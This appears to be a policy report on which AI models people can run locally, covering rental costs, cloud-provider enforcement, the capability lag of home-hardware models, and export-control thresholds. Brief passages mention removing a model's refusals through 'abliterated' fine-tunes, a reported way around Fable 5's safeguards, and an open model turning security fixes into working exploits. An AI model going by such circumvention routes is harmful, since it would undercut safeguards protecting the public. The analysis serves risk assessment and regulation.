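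For the price of one RTX 5090, someone could rent a machine able to run Kimi K3 for 103 hours. The model's weights need about 49 times the card's memory. Someone who wanted advice on one dangerous procedure could rent the machine for an evening. Downloading the 1.56 TB of weights would take about three and a half hours of the rental over a one-gigabit connection, adding about $220.

Cyberattacks cost more, but far less than buying a server. In the British and American tests described earlier, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If each attempt took a full day on the rented machine, all ten would cost $15,360. The actual cost could be much lower, because a server can run several attempts at once.

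Compression narrows the cost gap between buying and renting but reduces quality. Langer describes a 1-bit copy of Kimi K3 that takes up 594 GB and keeps about 79 percent of the original's accuracy. Seven of the 96 GB cards could hold it for $92,750, which is still equal to two months' continuous rent. The copy would also fail a requirement to keep 90 percent of the original's score.

A rule that counted only hardware people own would treat Kimi K3 as out of reach for nearly everyone. If rented machines count, anyone who could afford a second-hand car could afford to run it.

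### Can a cloud company stop a dangerous model?

A reasonable argument for leaving rented machines out is that the risk from local models comes from the lack of an intermediary, and a rental company is an intermediary that a government can order to refuse customers.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) relies on this power. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the US government to review open-weight models for safety and ban those that fail. The usual objection is that a ban can't work after release, because copies spread around the world in minutes and only law-abiding companies would obey. MacCarthy replies that people would still have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft,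 and a US ban could reach all of these. Some people would break the law, as they do with gun bans, but the models would become harder to find and much less attractive to ordinary users.

The argument works better for large models than for small ones. A person who has already downloaded gpt-oss-20b needs neither Hugging Face nor Amazon to keep using it. Someone with a copy of Kimi K3 still needs a server to run it at a useful speed, and ordering cloud companies not to run it would remove the cheapest way to get one. Cloud companies may therefore be the best place to enforce a ban on models of this size.

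Also, a rental company's power to refuse service protects people only when a law, a contract or a warning gives the company grounds to use it. Hyperstack, for example, advertises its machines for running Kimi K3 and has no reason to turn away a customer who wants to run it.

An attacker could get around a ban by renting servers from a foreign provider. MacCarthy concedes that US law can't easily reach offshore facilities, and proposes international cooperation, above all with China. The two governments already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres, so an agreement on a few clearly dangerous models is plausible. But it would have to cover every country with suitable servers to rent. US export controls on advanced chips limit how many of these servers some countries have, although an attacker needs only two for a few days.

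Weak identity checks could defeat a domestic ban. A company that asks only for an email address and a payment card may not know who is using the machine. An attacker could use a stolen card, take over a real customer's account or set up a shell company. Stricter checks would stop some attackers and make the rest easier to trace. They would do little to stop an attacker with a genuine identity and no criminal record, because the company would have no reason to refuse that person.

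A provider that rents out a bare machine normally knows how many chips a customer is using, for how long, and how much data goes in and out, so it could notice a 1.56 TB download from Hugging Face. But a customer can bring the weights in as an encrypted file, and some recent chips also encrypt data in memory so that the owner of the machine can't read it. From outside, the activity of 16 chips looks much the same whether the customer is using them to plan an attack or to summarise insurance claims. The provider could require access to its customers' work, but that would remove the privacy that hospitals and law firms need from a rented machine.

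A risk assessment that relies on a provider to catch misuse as it happens should count rented machines as local. Excluding them is defensible only when the sole safeguard at issue is a ban on particular models or customers, and the provider is legally bound by the ban and checks who its customers are. Someone who can rent from a provider that meets neither condition is in nearly the same position as someone who owns the machine.

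### Why fixed limits drift

Suppose a regulator had written a rule in early 2025 that counted a model as locally runnable if it fitted on a card costing no more than $2,000. At the RTX 5090's official price, the limit would have been 32 GB of memory. By November 2026 that card cost 3.3 times as much, so the rule would no longer have covered models that needed it, though they were just as dangerous and existing cards could still run them. Over a longer period, a fixed price limit would more likely cover more and more models, because hardware usually gets cheaper for the same performance.

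A limit set by memory doesn't depend on changing prices, but the number of people who have that much memory still changes. In November 2025, 8.13 percent of computers in the Steam survey had a 16 GB card, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070* (2025). A year later the share was 17.07 percent. Even if problems with the survey account for part of the increase, a 16 GB limit chosen to describe a minority of enthusiasts would now describe a much larger group.

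What a model can do with a given amount of memory also changes. Langer's example is Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba released in April 2026. It scored 77.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while the company's previous flagship, with 397 billion parameters, scored 76.2. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, the older model's weights take up about 214 GB and the newer one's less than 15 GB. A rule with a 24 GB limit would have excluded this level of programming ability until April, then included it without any change to the rule's wording or to people's hardware.

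Better software can have the same effect on a speed requirement. Langer cites users' measurements in which an optimised program raised the speed of DeepSeek V4 Flash on a single 24 GB gaming card from about 3 tokens a second to nearly 26. Under a rule that required 10 tokens a second, the program would have taken the model from too slow to fast enough without any change to the model or the card.

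A threshold based on ownership would adjust automatically to some of these changes. If a rule counted any amount of graphics memory found in at least 5 percent of Steam computers, a 16 GB card would have qualified in November 2025, July 2026 and November 2026, despite the survey's swings, while 24 GB cards, at 2.32 percent, would still fall short. But the rule would not account for hardware people can rent, and someone would still have to test what the latest models can do in 16 GB.

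## How far locally runnable models trail the frontier

Models that people can run at home usually reach a given level of ability some months after frontier models, the best available anywhere. During that lag, people can get the ability only from a provider that can monitor and refuse requests, or by running an open-weight model on a server. The length of the lag therefore affects how much time defenders have to prepare.

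### Epoch AI's study of a single gaming card

The main estimate for home hardware comes from Epoch AI's August 2025 analysis, which considered only open-weight models that fit the memory limits described earlier for the top gaming card of the time. Epoch picked strong candidates from public rankings and took most of their scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

Epoch then fitted two straight lines to the scores by release date, one for the best models that fit on a card and one for the frontier. The lag is the average distance between the lines, in months.

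| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | which answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

The first three results agree partly because the index includes the other two tests. On LM Arena, the small models gained about 125 points a year while the frontier gained 80, so the 12.4-month average probably overstates the lag at the end of the period. The gap can't keep closing at that rate indefinitely, since a model that fits on one card can't outscore the best model overall.

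Epoch's main caveat is that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Tuning is easier when the questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models of all sizes were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. If the same four-month difference applied to Epoch's small models, their lag on the exam questions would be about 11 months instead of 7.

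Epoch expects that including models that need offloading or heavier compression would shorten the lag modestly.

The averages hide large differences between models. For four models in Epoch's data, the table below shows how long before each one's release a frontier model first scored at least as high.

| Model, summer 2025 | Parameters | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Artificial Analysis index | LM Arena |
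|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | 32 billion | 7.3 months | 7.3 months | 7.3 months | no score |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 (Alibaba) | 31 billion | 7.8 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 21 billion | 10.7 | 14.8 | 8.0 | 14.8 |
| Hunyuan-4B (Tencent) | 4 billion | 10.7 | 17.1 | no score | no score |

These lags are coarse because frontier scores rise in jumps. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, was the first model to reach EXAONE's score on all three tests, so EXAONE's lag is the same on each test. The choice of test still matters. Hunyuan-4B, small enough for a phone, was level with gpt-oss-20b on science questions but more than two months further behind on MMLU-Pro. Depending on the test, an assessor could truthfully report a lag of 11 or 17 months for the same model.

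### What 2026 scores suggest

Epoch AI has not updated the study, and in late November 2026 its *Open-weight models* list included nothing newer on home hardware. Other published scores allow two rough checks.

The first uses the Artificial Analysis index. Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the 27-billion-parameter model scored within one point of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai with about 750 billion parameters. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) had matched GLM-5.2 in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in early March. A model that fits on a gaming graphics card therefore came close to GPT-5.4's level a little over five months after GPT-5.4 was released.

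The second check uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and gives a longer lag. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score ten months earlier. Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model released in January, was less than six months behind the frontier on the same index. The smaller model was therefore more than four months further behind, although a different model of its size might have done better.

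Lags of 5 and 10 months are broadly in line with Epoch's original range of 6 to 12 months. Two models are too few to tell whether the lag has changed.

### Open-weight models of any size

Most published estimates compare the frontier with the best open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI estimated that these models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better. This test is generous because an open-weight model could score lower than the frontier and still count as level if the difference was within the index's margin of error. When the open-weight model had to score strictly higher, the estimate rose to six months.

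*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a hosted model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

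The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind in a long simulated attack. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Barry put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind in an October analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

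None of these figures measures the lag for home hardware, because the leading open-weight models need servers or expensive workstations. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, GLM-5.2's weights take up about 400 GB, more than twelve RTX 5090s can hold. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), a talk by the founder of a company that helps customers run AI locally, suggests running it on a high-end workstation or a server with eight 96 GB cards. At the price given earlier, the cards alone would cost $106,000. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Raschka's leading model, needs two eight-chip servers.

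Raschka's three-month lag is appropriate for users who can rent a server, at least for general ability. A regulator who applied it to laptops would underestimate how long dangerous abilities take to reach home users. An assessment that covers both kinds of user therefore needs two lags.

A lag also isn't a measure of a model's safety. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, which was six months behind the frontier, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

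### Single questions and long tasks

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University and Together AI asked how many ordinary queries local models could already handle. They tested more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters, on hardware ranging from an Apple M4 Max desktop to data-centre chips. The queries were 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning problems and about 38,500 exam questions.

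The model had to answer the problems and exam questions correctly. For the chat prompts, an AI judge had to rate its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B. That model is strong but open-weight, so success did not require matching the best hosted models of the time.

The much-quoted result is that local models could answer 88.7 percent of the queries. That figure counts every query that at least one of the 20-odd models answered successfully, so a user would have to know which model to ask each time to match it. Picking the best answer afterwards can raise a score a great deal. For example, MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so if 20 models guessed independently, at least one would be right 88 percent of the time. Real models do much better than guessing and tend to make some of the same mistakes, but the calculation shows why the combined figure is a poor measure of any one model.

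The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on 71.3 percent. It qualified as local because it uses few parameters for each token, but its weights are too large for a gaming graphics card, and the team ran it on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. Qwen3-14B, which fits easily on such a card, averaged 60 percent, and Qwen3-4B averaged just under 50 percent. Local models have still improved rapidly, from 23.2 percent for the best one in 2023.

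All these queries were single-turn, meaning that the model answered once and the exchange ended. An agent has to get through many steps, and each one depends on those before it. Suppose a model succeeds at each step with a fixed probability and can't recover from a mistake:

chance of finishing = (chance of success at each step)^(number of steps)

A small difference in accuracy on single questions can become a large one over a long task. If a model succeeded at each step 88.7 percent of the time, it would have about a 2 percent chance of completing a 32-step attack like The Last Ones. At 95 percent per step, the chance would be 19 percent. These figures aren't predictions, because real agents can retry and some steps are much harder than others.

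Evidence is mixed on whether the lag is longer for long tasks. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released seven months earlier that was not at the frontier. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, close to Epoch's general estimate, based on data from the evaluation group METR on how long a task models can complete.

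Both comparisons involve models that need servers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran a smaller test on two agent benchmarks and report that the general patterns held, but the 88.7 percent figure does not include that test. Epoch's study of models on home graphics cards used exam questions and users' votes, so it doesn't measure the lag for agents. That lag is probably longer, because an agent's long context leaves less of the card's memory for the model.

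### How the limits change the lag

A tighter memory limit or a longer context forces the user onto a smaller model, which lengthens the lag. The "densing law", which Osman cites from the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, gives a way to estimate by how much. Its authors studied 51 open-weight models on five benchmarks and found that the number of parameters needed for a given score halved about every three and a half months. If that rate holds:

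extra lag in months = 3.5 × log₂(old size limit / new size limit)

This table applies the formula to the size limits calculated earlier, which assume 4-bit weights and a KV cache like Qwen3-32B's.

| Card and context | Largest model | Extra lag |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 8,192 tokens | 53 billion parameters | none (starting point) |
| RTX 4090, 8,192 tokens | 39 billion | 1.5 months |
| RTX 5090, 131,072 tokens | 23 billion | 4.2 months |
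| RTX 4090, 131,072 tokens | 9 billion | 9.0 months |

On this estimate, requiring enough context for a demanding agent adds more to the lag than moving from the RTX 5090 to the older card. The effect of context would be much smaller for models with a more compact cache.

The formula can be badly wrong for individual models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares open-weight models that fit on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. In May, the best was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. Qwen3.6-27B scored one point less, though the formula would put it almost a year behind a model of DeepSeek's size. This is partly because the Qwen model is dense, while DeepSeek's has only 13 billion active parameters. The score of 47 was also for the uncompressed model, so the compressed 81 GB copy that fits on the laptop may have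 had no advantage over Qwen's.

Extra memory can still help, despite Qwen's near-tie. Qwen3.6-27B also slightly outperformed Alibaba's older 397-billion-parameter model at fixing software bugs, but according to the write-up of Osman's talk, the larger model still did better in several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning. The lag for small models may therefore be short in programming but longer for harms that depend on specialised knowledge, such as help with a biological weapon.

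The choice of benchmarks can even eliminate the measured lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's results for Kimi K3. The model beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them, so an assessor who used only those 12 would find no lag.

Comparing scores from different versions of the same index can also mislead. In August 2026, Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In November, Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 20, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Yet Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* shows Inkling ahead of the Qwen model on the company's Progress Index. This is probably because the tests that make up the Intelligence Index changed; Raschka says they differ between versions.

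### Forecasts for home hardware

Osman forecast in 2026 that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 within about 18 months, by late 2027, and called this conservative. This would be a future, smaller model, since GLM-5.2 itself, with 744 billion parameters, will never fit. The forecast is consistent with the densing law, which implies that an equally capable model would be small enough for the RTX 5090 in about 13 months with a short context, or nearly 18 months with a context of 131,072 tokens.

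By August, the forecast had almost come true on one index, where Qwen 3.8 27B scored within a point of GLM-5.2. Either small models are improving much faster than Osman expected, or the index misses some of what the larger model can do. Osman named no test that would settle the matter. For cyber risk, The Last Ones would be a good test because AISI has already measured how far GLM-5.2 gets in it. The small model would have to attempt it with the context and token budget that a home graphics card allows.

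In June 2026, Pateder made a longer forecast in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, for models at about the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It covers laptops costing $1,000 to $5,000 and assumes that the best open-weight models stay about four months behind the frontier. Pateder expects small models to match Fable 5 in real work 6 to 12 months after they match it on benchmarks, a large allowance for tuning.

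Pateder also assumes that laptops don't improve, and considers this conservative. Normally it would be, but memory prices have risen during 2026, so $1,000 may buy less memory next year than it did in June. Better models could then fit on existing laptops while becoming more expensive for new buyers to run.

A simpler method is to add the lag Epoch found in 2025, 6 to 12 months, to the present date. Models that fit on a gaming card would then match the benchmark scores of December 2026's hosted models between June and December 2027. This assumes that the lag still holds and that small models can reproduce the frontier's latest gains. AISI cautions against the second assumption even for large open-weight models. Its July results did not show whether those models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

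## What export controls and AI laws measure instead

The main laws and export rules on AI models don't depend on what hardware a model needs to run. Regulators instead count its parameters or the computation used to train it, check whether the developer has published the weights, or control the chips. They wrote most of these rules for other purposes, such as keeping advanced models from rival states, so ignoring home computers is a fault only when an assessor uses one of the rules to decide which models people can run locally.

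### The American threshold of 10^26 operations

The most detailed US attempt to control model weights was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule published that January by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. The rule added an entry, ECCN 4E091, to the department's list of controlled goods to cover the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Exporting these weights anywhere in the world would have required a licence or an exception. The bureau would have refused licences by default for most countries outside a group of 18 allies and partners.

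The rule includes a formula for counting the operations in a simple network. For a language model, it becomes:

training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to calculate how the parameters should change. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count, because the others are not used for that token. The table applies the formula to developers' published figures for the main stage of training.

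| Model | Parameters counted | Training tokens | Training operations | Weights at 0.54 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 18 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 362 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8 billion | 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | 18 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 219 GB |

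The first two models took almost the same computation to train, but DeepSeek-R1 needs about 20 times as much memory as the other. Training compute therefore can't distinguish a model that runs on a gaming card from one that needs a server.

Llama 3.1 405B shows why the line of 10^26 operations would fail as a test of whether a model can run locally. *The Open Weight Paradox* also estimates that its training compute was well below the line, yet even its compressed weights would nearly fill the memory of seven RTX 5090s. A model small enough for a gaming card is very unlikely to cross the line through its own training. A dense model with 30 billion parameters would have to train on about 556 trillion tokens to reach it, more than 15 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3.

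The bureau also left hardware out of its account of the danger. It warned that a terrorist organisation with an advanced model's weights could gain "permanent access to the full range of capabilities of that model". To run a model the size of Kimi K3, the group would also need two eight-chip servers or a company willing to rent them out.

### Exemptions for published weights

4E091 didn't cover published weights. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged the best ones less powerful than the best closed models. It also thought that, for now, the benefits of open-weight models to safety researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. The exemption would have applied to both gpt-oss-20b, which runs on a laptop, and Kimi K3, which doesn't run at a useful speed on any home computer.

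The bureau also exempted some closed models, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal one if a better model was free to download. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model on a range of benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. The threshold therefore rose as the best open-weight model improved. If it were 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, a company could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26.

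To give exporters certainty, the bureau said the figure shouldn't fall as training methods improved. A company with better methods could therefore train a closed model stronger than the best open one and still be exempt.

The floor also didn't account for the hardware needed to run the open-weight model. Suppose Kimi K3 had set the floor, and a company had a smaller, slightly weaker closed model that fitted on one gaming graphics card. The smaller model would probably be exempt, on the grounds that anyone who wanted its abilities could download Kimi K3. That reasoning is fair for a foreign government with its own data centres, but someone with only that card can't run Kimi K3 at a useful speed and would gain a great deal from the smaller model.

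People often modify open-weight models, so the rule set a limit on modification. A model derived from published weights stayed exempt unless the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.) If the percentage refers to the original model's training, it sets the higher limit only when that training took more than 10^26 operations.

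This test separates light modification from major new training, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the change is. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly a ten-thousandth of the limit, and removing a model's refusals can take far less compute. The "abliterated" Qwopus model described earlier would almost certainly count as a minor variant.

The rule covered distillation from closed models. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the exporter had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add the operations used to train that other model as well. A small phone model distilled from a large one could therefore count as a 10^26-operation model.

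That safeguard would not have covered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. DeepSeek published the weights of both this model and the larger one, so this model was exempt, even though a compressed copy fits on a gaming graphics card.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's provision on foreign-made models, a controlled model also remained controlled after fine-tuning or quantization, so a company could not have avoided the provision by exporting a 4-bit copy.

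None of this took practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes 4E091 as still unenforced more than a year later.

### Parameter counts and the EU's lower threshold

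President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used both parameter count and training compute. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, and set an interim threshold of 10^26 training operations for reporting to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A parameter count is a better guide than training compute to what hardware a model needs, because it largely determines how much memory the weights take up. But the order set a minimum parameter count, so it excluded the models that are easiest to run. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, for example, falls below the minimum, yet it is small enough to run on a phone and matched gpt-oss-20b on science questions.

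The European Union's AI Act uses a lower training-compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The Commission's criteria include the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of users, but not the hardware needed to run the model.

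DeepSeek-R1 falls below the EU threshold by the estimate in the table, but it is too large for a home computer, since its weights take up about 362 GB even at 4 bits. Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold but needs less memory.

The AI Act also exempts developers from preparing certain technical documents if they publish a model's weights, describe its design and release it under a free and open-source licence. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk.

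The licence can matter more here than the model's size. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, and the Commission's guidelines don't accept licences with such limits. Llama 3.1 8B would therefore fail a test based on the exemption, although it runs on an ordinary laptop.

### For and against training compute

Training compute has practical advantages as a legal measure. Developers set a compute budget before training begins, as the bureau pointed out, so they can tell in advance which rules will apply. A regulator can also act before release, the only time it can keep open weights from spreading.

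The number is harder to dispute than a benchmark score. A developer can calculate it from training records, while a benchmark score depends on the questions and on how many attempts and tokens the model is allowed. The number also stays the same after release, whereas how well a model runs on a home computer can change quickly, as it did when better software sped up DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Training compute is also related to what a model can do. The bureau cited research showing that performance depends largely on a model's size, training data and training compute. It called compute a "reasonable proxy" and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

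The main objection is that the relationship between training compute and ability depends on a model's design and training method, and both keep improving. Distillation and more efficient training let later models reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models over time. Extra compute at inference has a similar effect, as Ord argues.

The EU and American rules also treat synthetic training data differently. The EU counts the computation used to generate it. The American rule counted that computation only above the 10 percent limit, and then sometimes added the training of the model that produced the data. A company could therefore correctly report two different totals for the same model. Regulators also have to rely on developers' figures or make their own estimates, and estimating is difficult when a foreign company doesn't publish how many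 tokens it used.

Despite these problems, a regulator could use training compute to decide which developers must test their models before release, because it is easy to calculate and available in time. It could work reasonably well if the regulator lowered the threshold as methods improved and could add exceptional models below it. Training compute still wouldn't show who could run a model after release.

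### Access to a hosted model as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 rule placed no new restrictions on online access through apps or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers' software send requests to a hosted model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took the opposite approach.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a June 12 order that barred any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

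The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws found in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

The directive's legal basis was uncertain. US law can treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, notes that the letter treated API access as a release. The department had consistently held that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

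An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers other possible grounds for the restriction. The government could have argued that particular answers contained controlled technology, but its letter identified no such answers and restricted the models themselves. It could also have relied on an entry in the control list, but this was unlikely because the Biden-era rule was supposed to create the entry for model weights.

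Tech Policy Press points out that the weights of hosted models normally stay on American servers, and foreign customers get access only to what the models can do. A rule that treated online access as equivalent to having the weights would wrongly count hosted models as local, and Fable 5 is the clearest example. Its users couldn't download it, and Anthropic kept their data for 30 days to help detect attacks. Anthropic could also monitor every request and had just shown that it could switch the model off worldwide.

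The government withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and access began to return the next day.

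The shutdown may have encouraged local use. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that it helped Chinese developers of open-weight models. Lawfare describes a post in which Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models to "control their fate". It is unclear how many customers switched. A similar order in future would not reach those who moved to running models on their own machines.

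In August 2026, the White House reportedly left open-weight models out of its framework for testing advanced AI. This exclusion is almost the opposite of what a guide to local use needs, because it would omit Muse Glimmer, which runs on a gaming card, and include hosted models that nobody can run at home. MacCarthy, who wants the government's review to cover open weights, rejects the argument that safety features are pointless because users can remove them. He notes that fine-tuning can also remove them from closed models, and that nobody takes this as a reason to exclude closed models.

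### China's line between using a model and having it

China's draft controls of October 2026 treat online access differently from the June directive. The draft would add 40 technologies to the country's export catalogue, prohibiting the export of 14 and restricting the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 involve AI. The prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, so one of the draft's criteria is a model's training data.

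AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's controls would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through APIs. Websites and mobile apps would also be exempt, even when they use a controlled model. A customer in Brazil could therefore send questions to a model in China without this counting as an export, but installing the same model on a Brazilian server could require permission.

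Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. On October 22, an account affiliated with Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

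Of the lines discussed here, China's comes closest to separating hosted models from ones the user controls, but it depends on which country the model is in. Running a restricted model on a Chinese company's own servers in Singapore would apparently count as overseas deployment, even if the company logged every request. Someone in Shanghai who ran the same model on a laptop would not be exporting it. DeepSeek V4 Flash runs well on a high-end laptop, but it would presumably be exempt because its weights are already public.

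### Chips, data centres and memory bandwidth

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The supply of powerful chips could be one such chokepoint for a model the size of Kimi K3. Restricting that supply would do little about gpt-oss-20b, which runs on laptops that people already own.

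American chip controls mainly measure how fast a chip does arithmetic. They use a score called "total processing performance", which is the number of operations the chip does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Chips that score 4,800 or more are in the most tightly controlled group, as are some lower-scoring chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.

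Gaming cards face looser export controls because they are not "designed or marketed" for data centres. The advanced-chip controls don't apply to a gaming card that scores below 4,800, and exporters of higher-scoring cards can use a licence exception. The archived text of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) sets out the conditions. For China and other countries of concern, the exporter must notify the government at least 25 days in advance and provide the card's memory bandwidth and documents showing how the maker markets it. The distinction dates from 2023, so it didn't depend on the 2025 rule, which has been rescinded.

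How a company markets a card is a poor guide to whether ordinary people can run a model. If a definition counted every model that can run on cards not marketed for data centres, it would include GLM-5.2, even though that model needs eight workstation cards costing over $100,000 in total.

Arithmetic speed is also a weak measure of how well a chip runs models for one user, because memory limits how fast it writes. Nvidia's H20, a data-centre chip designed for China under the 2023 controls, shows the difference:

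| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | about 5,300 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB a second |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB a second |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB a second |

The H20 has less than half the RTX 4090's score, but it can hold a model four times as large and generate text about four times as fast.

The government has since added limits on bandwidth. In April 2025, it told chipmakers that they needed a licence to sell certain high-bandwidth chips to China. Intel told its Chinese customers that the limit was 1,400 GB a second for memory, with separate limits on connections to other chips. In January 2026, the Commerce Department said it would consider licences for China case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 GB a second of memory bandwidth, which includes the H200.

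The lower limit affects home users. Nvidia's RTX 5090 D V2, a gaming card for China, has 24 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,344 GB a second, compared with 32 GB and 1,792 GB a second for the ordinary RTX 5090. The bandwidth formula gives a maximum of 83 tokens a second for a dense model with 30 billion parameters on the Chinese card, compared with 110 on the ordinary one. That is still fast enough for almost any use, though the smaller memory leaves less room for context.

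Bandwidth is the legal measure most closely related to writing speed, but a limit on bandwidth alone would miss machines with large but slow memory. Nvidia's DGX Spark reads only 273 GB a second, far below either limit, but its memory of up to 128 GB can hold gpt-oss-120b, which is too large for any gaming card. Because that model has only 5.1 billion active parameters, the DGX Spark could run it at up to about 100 tokens a second.

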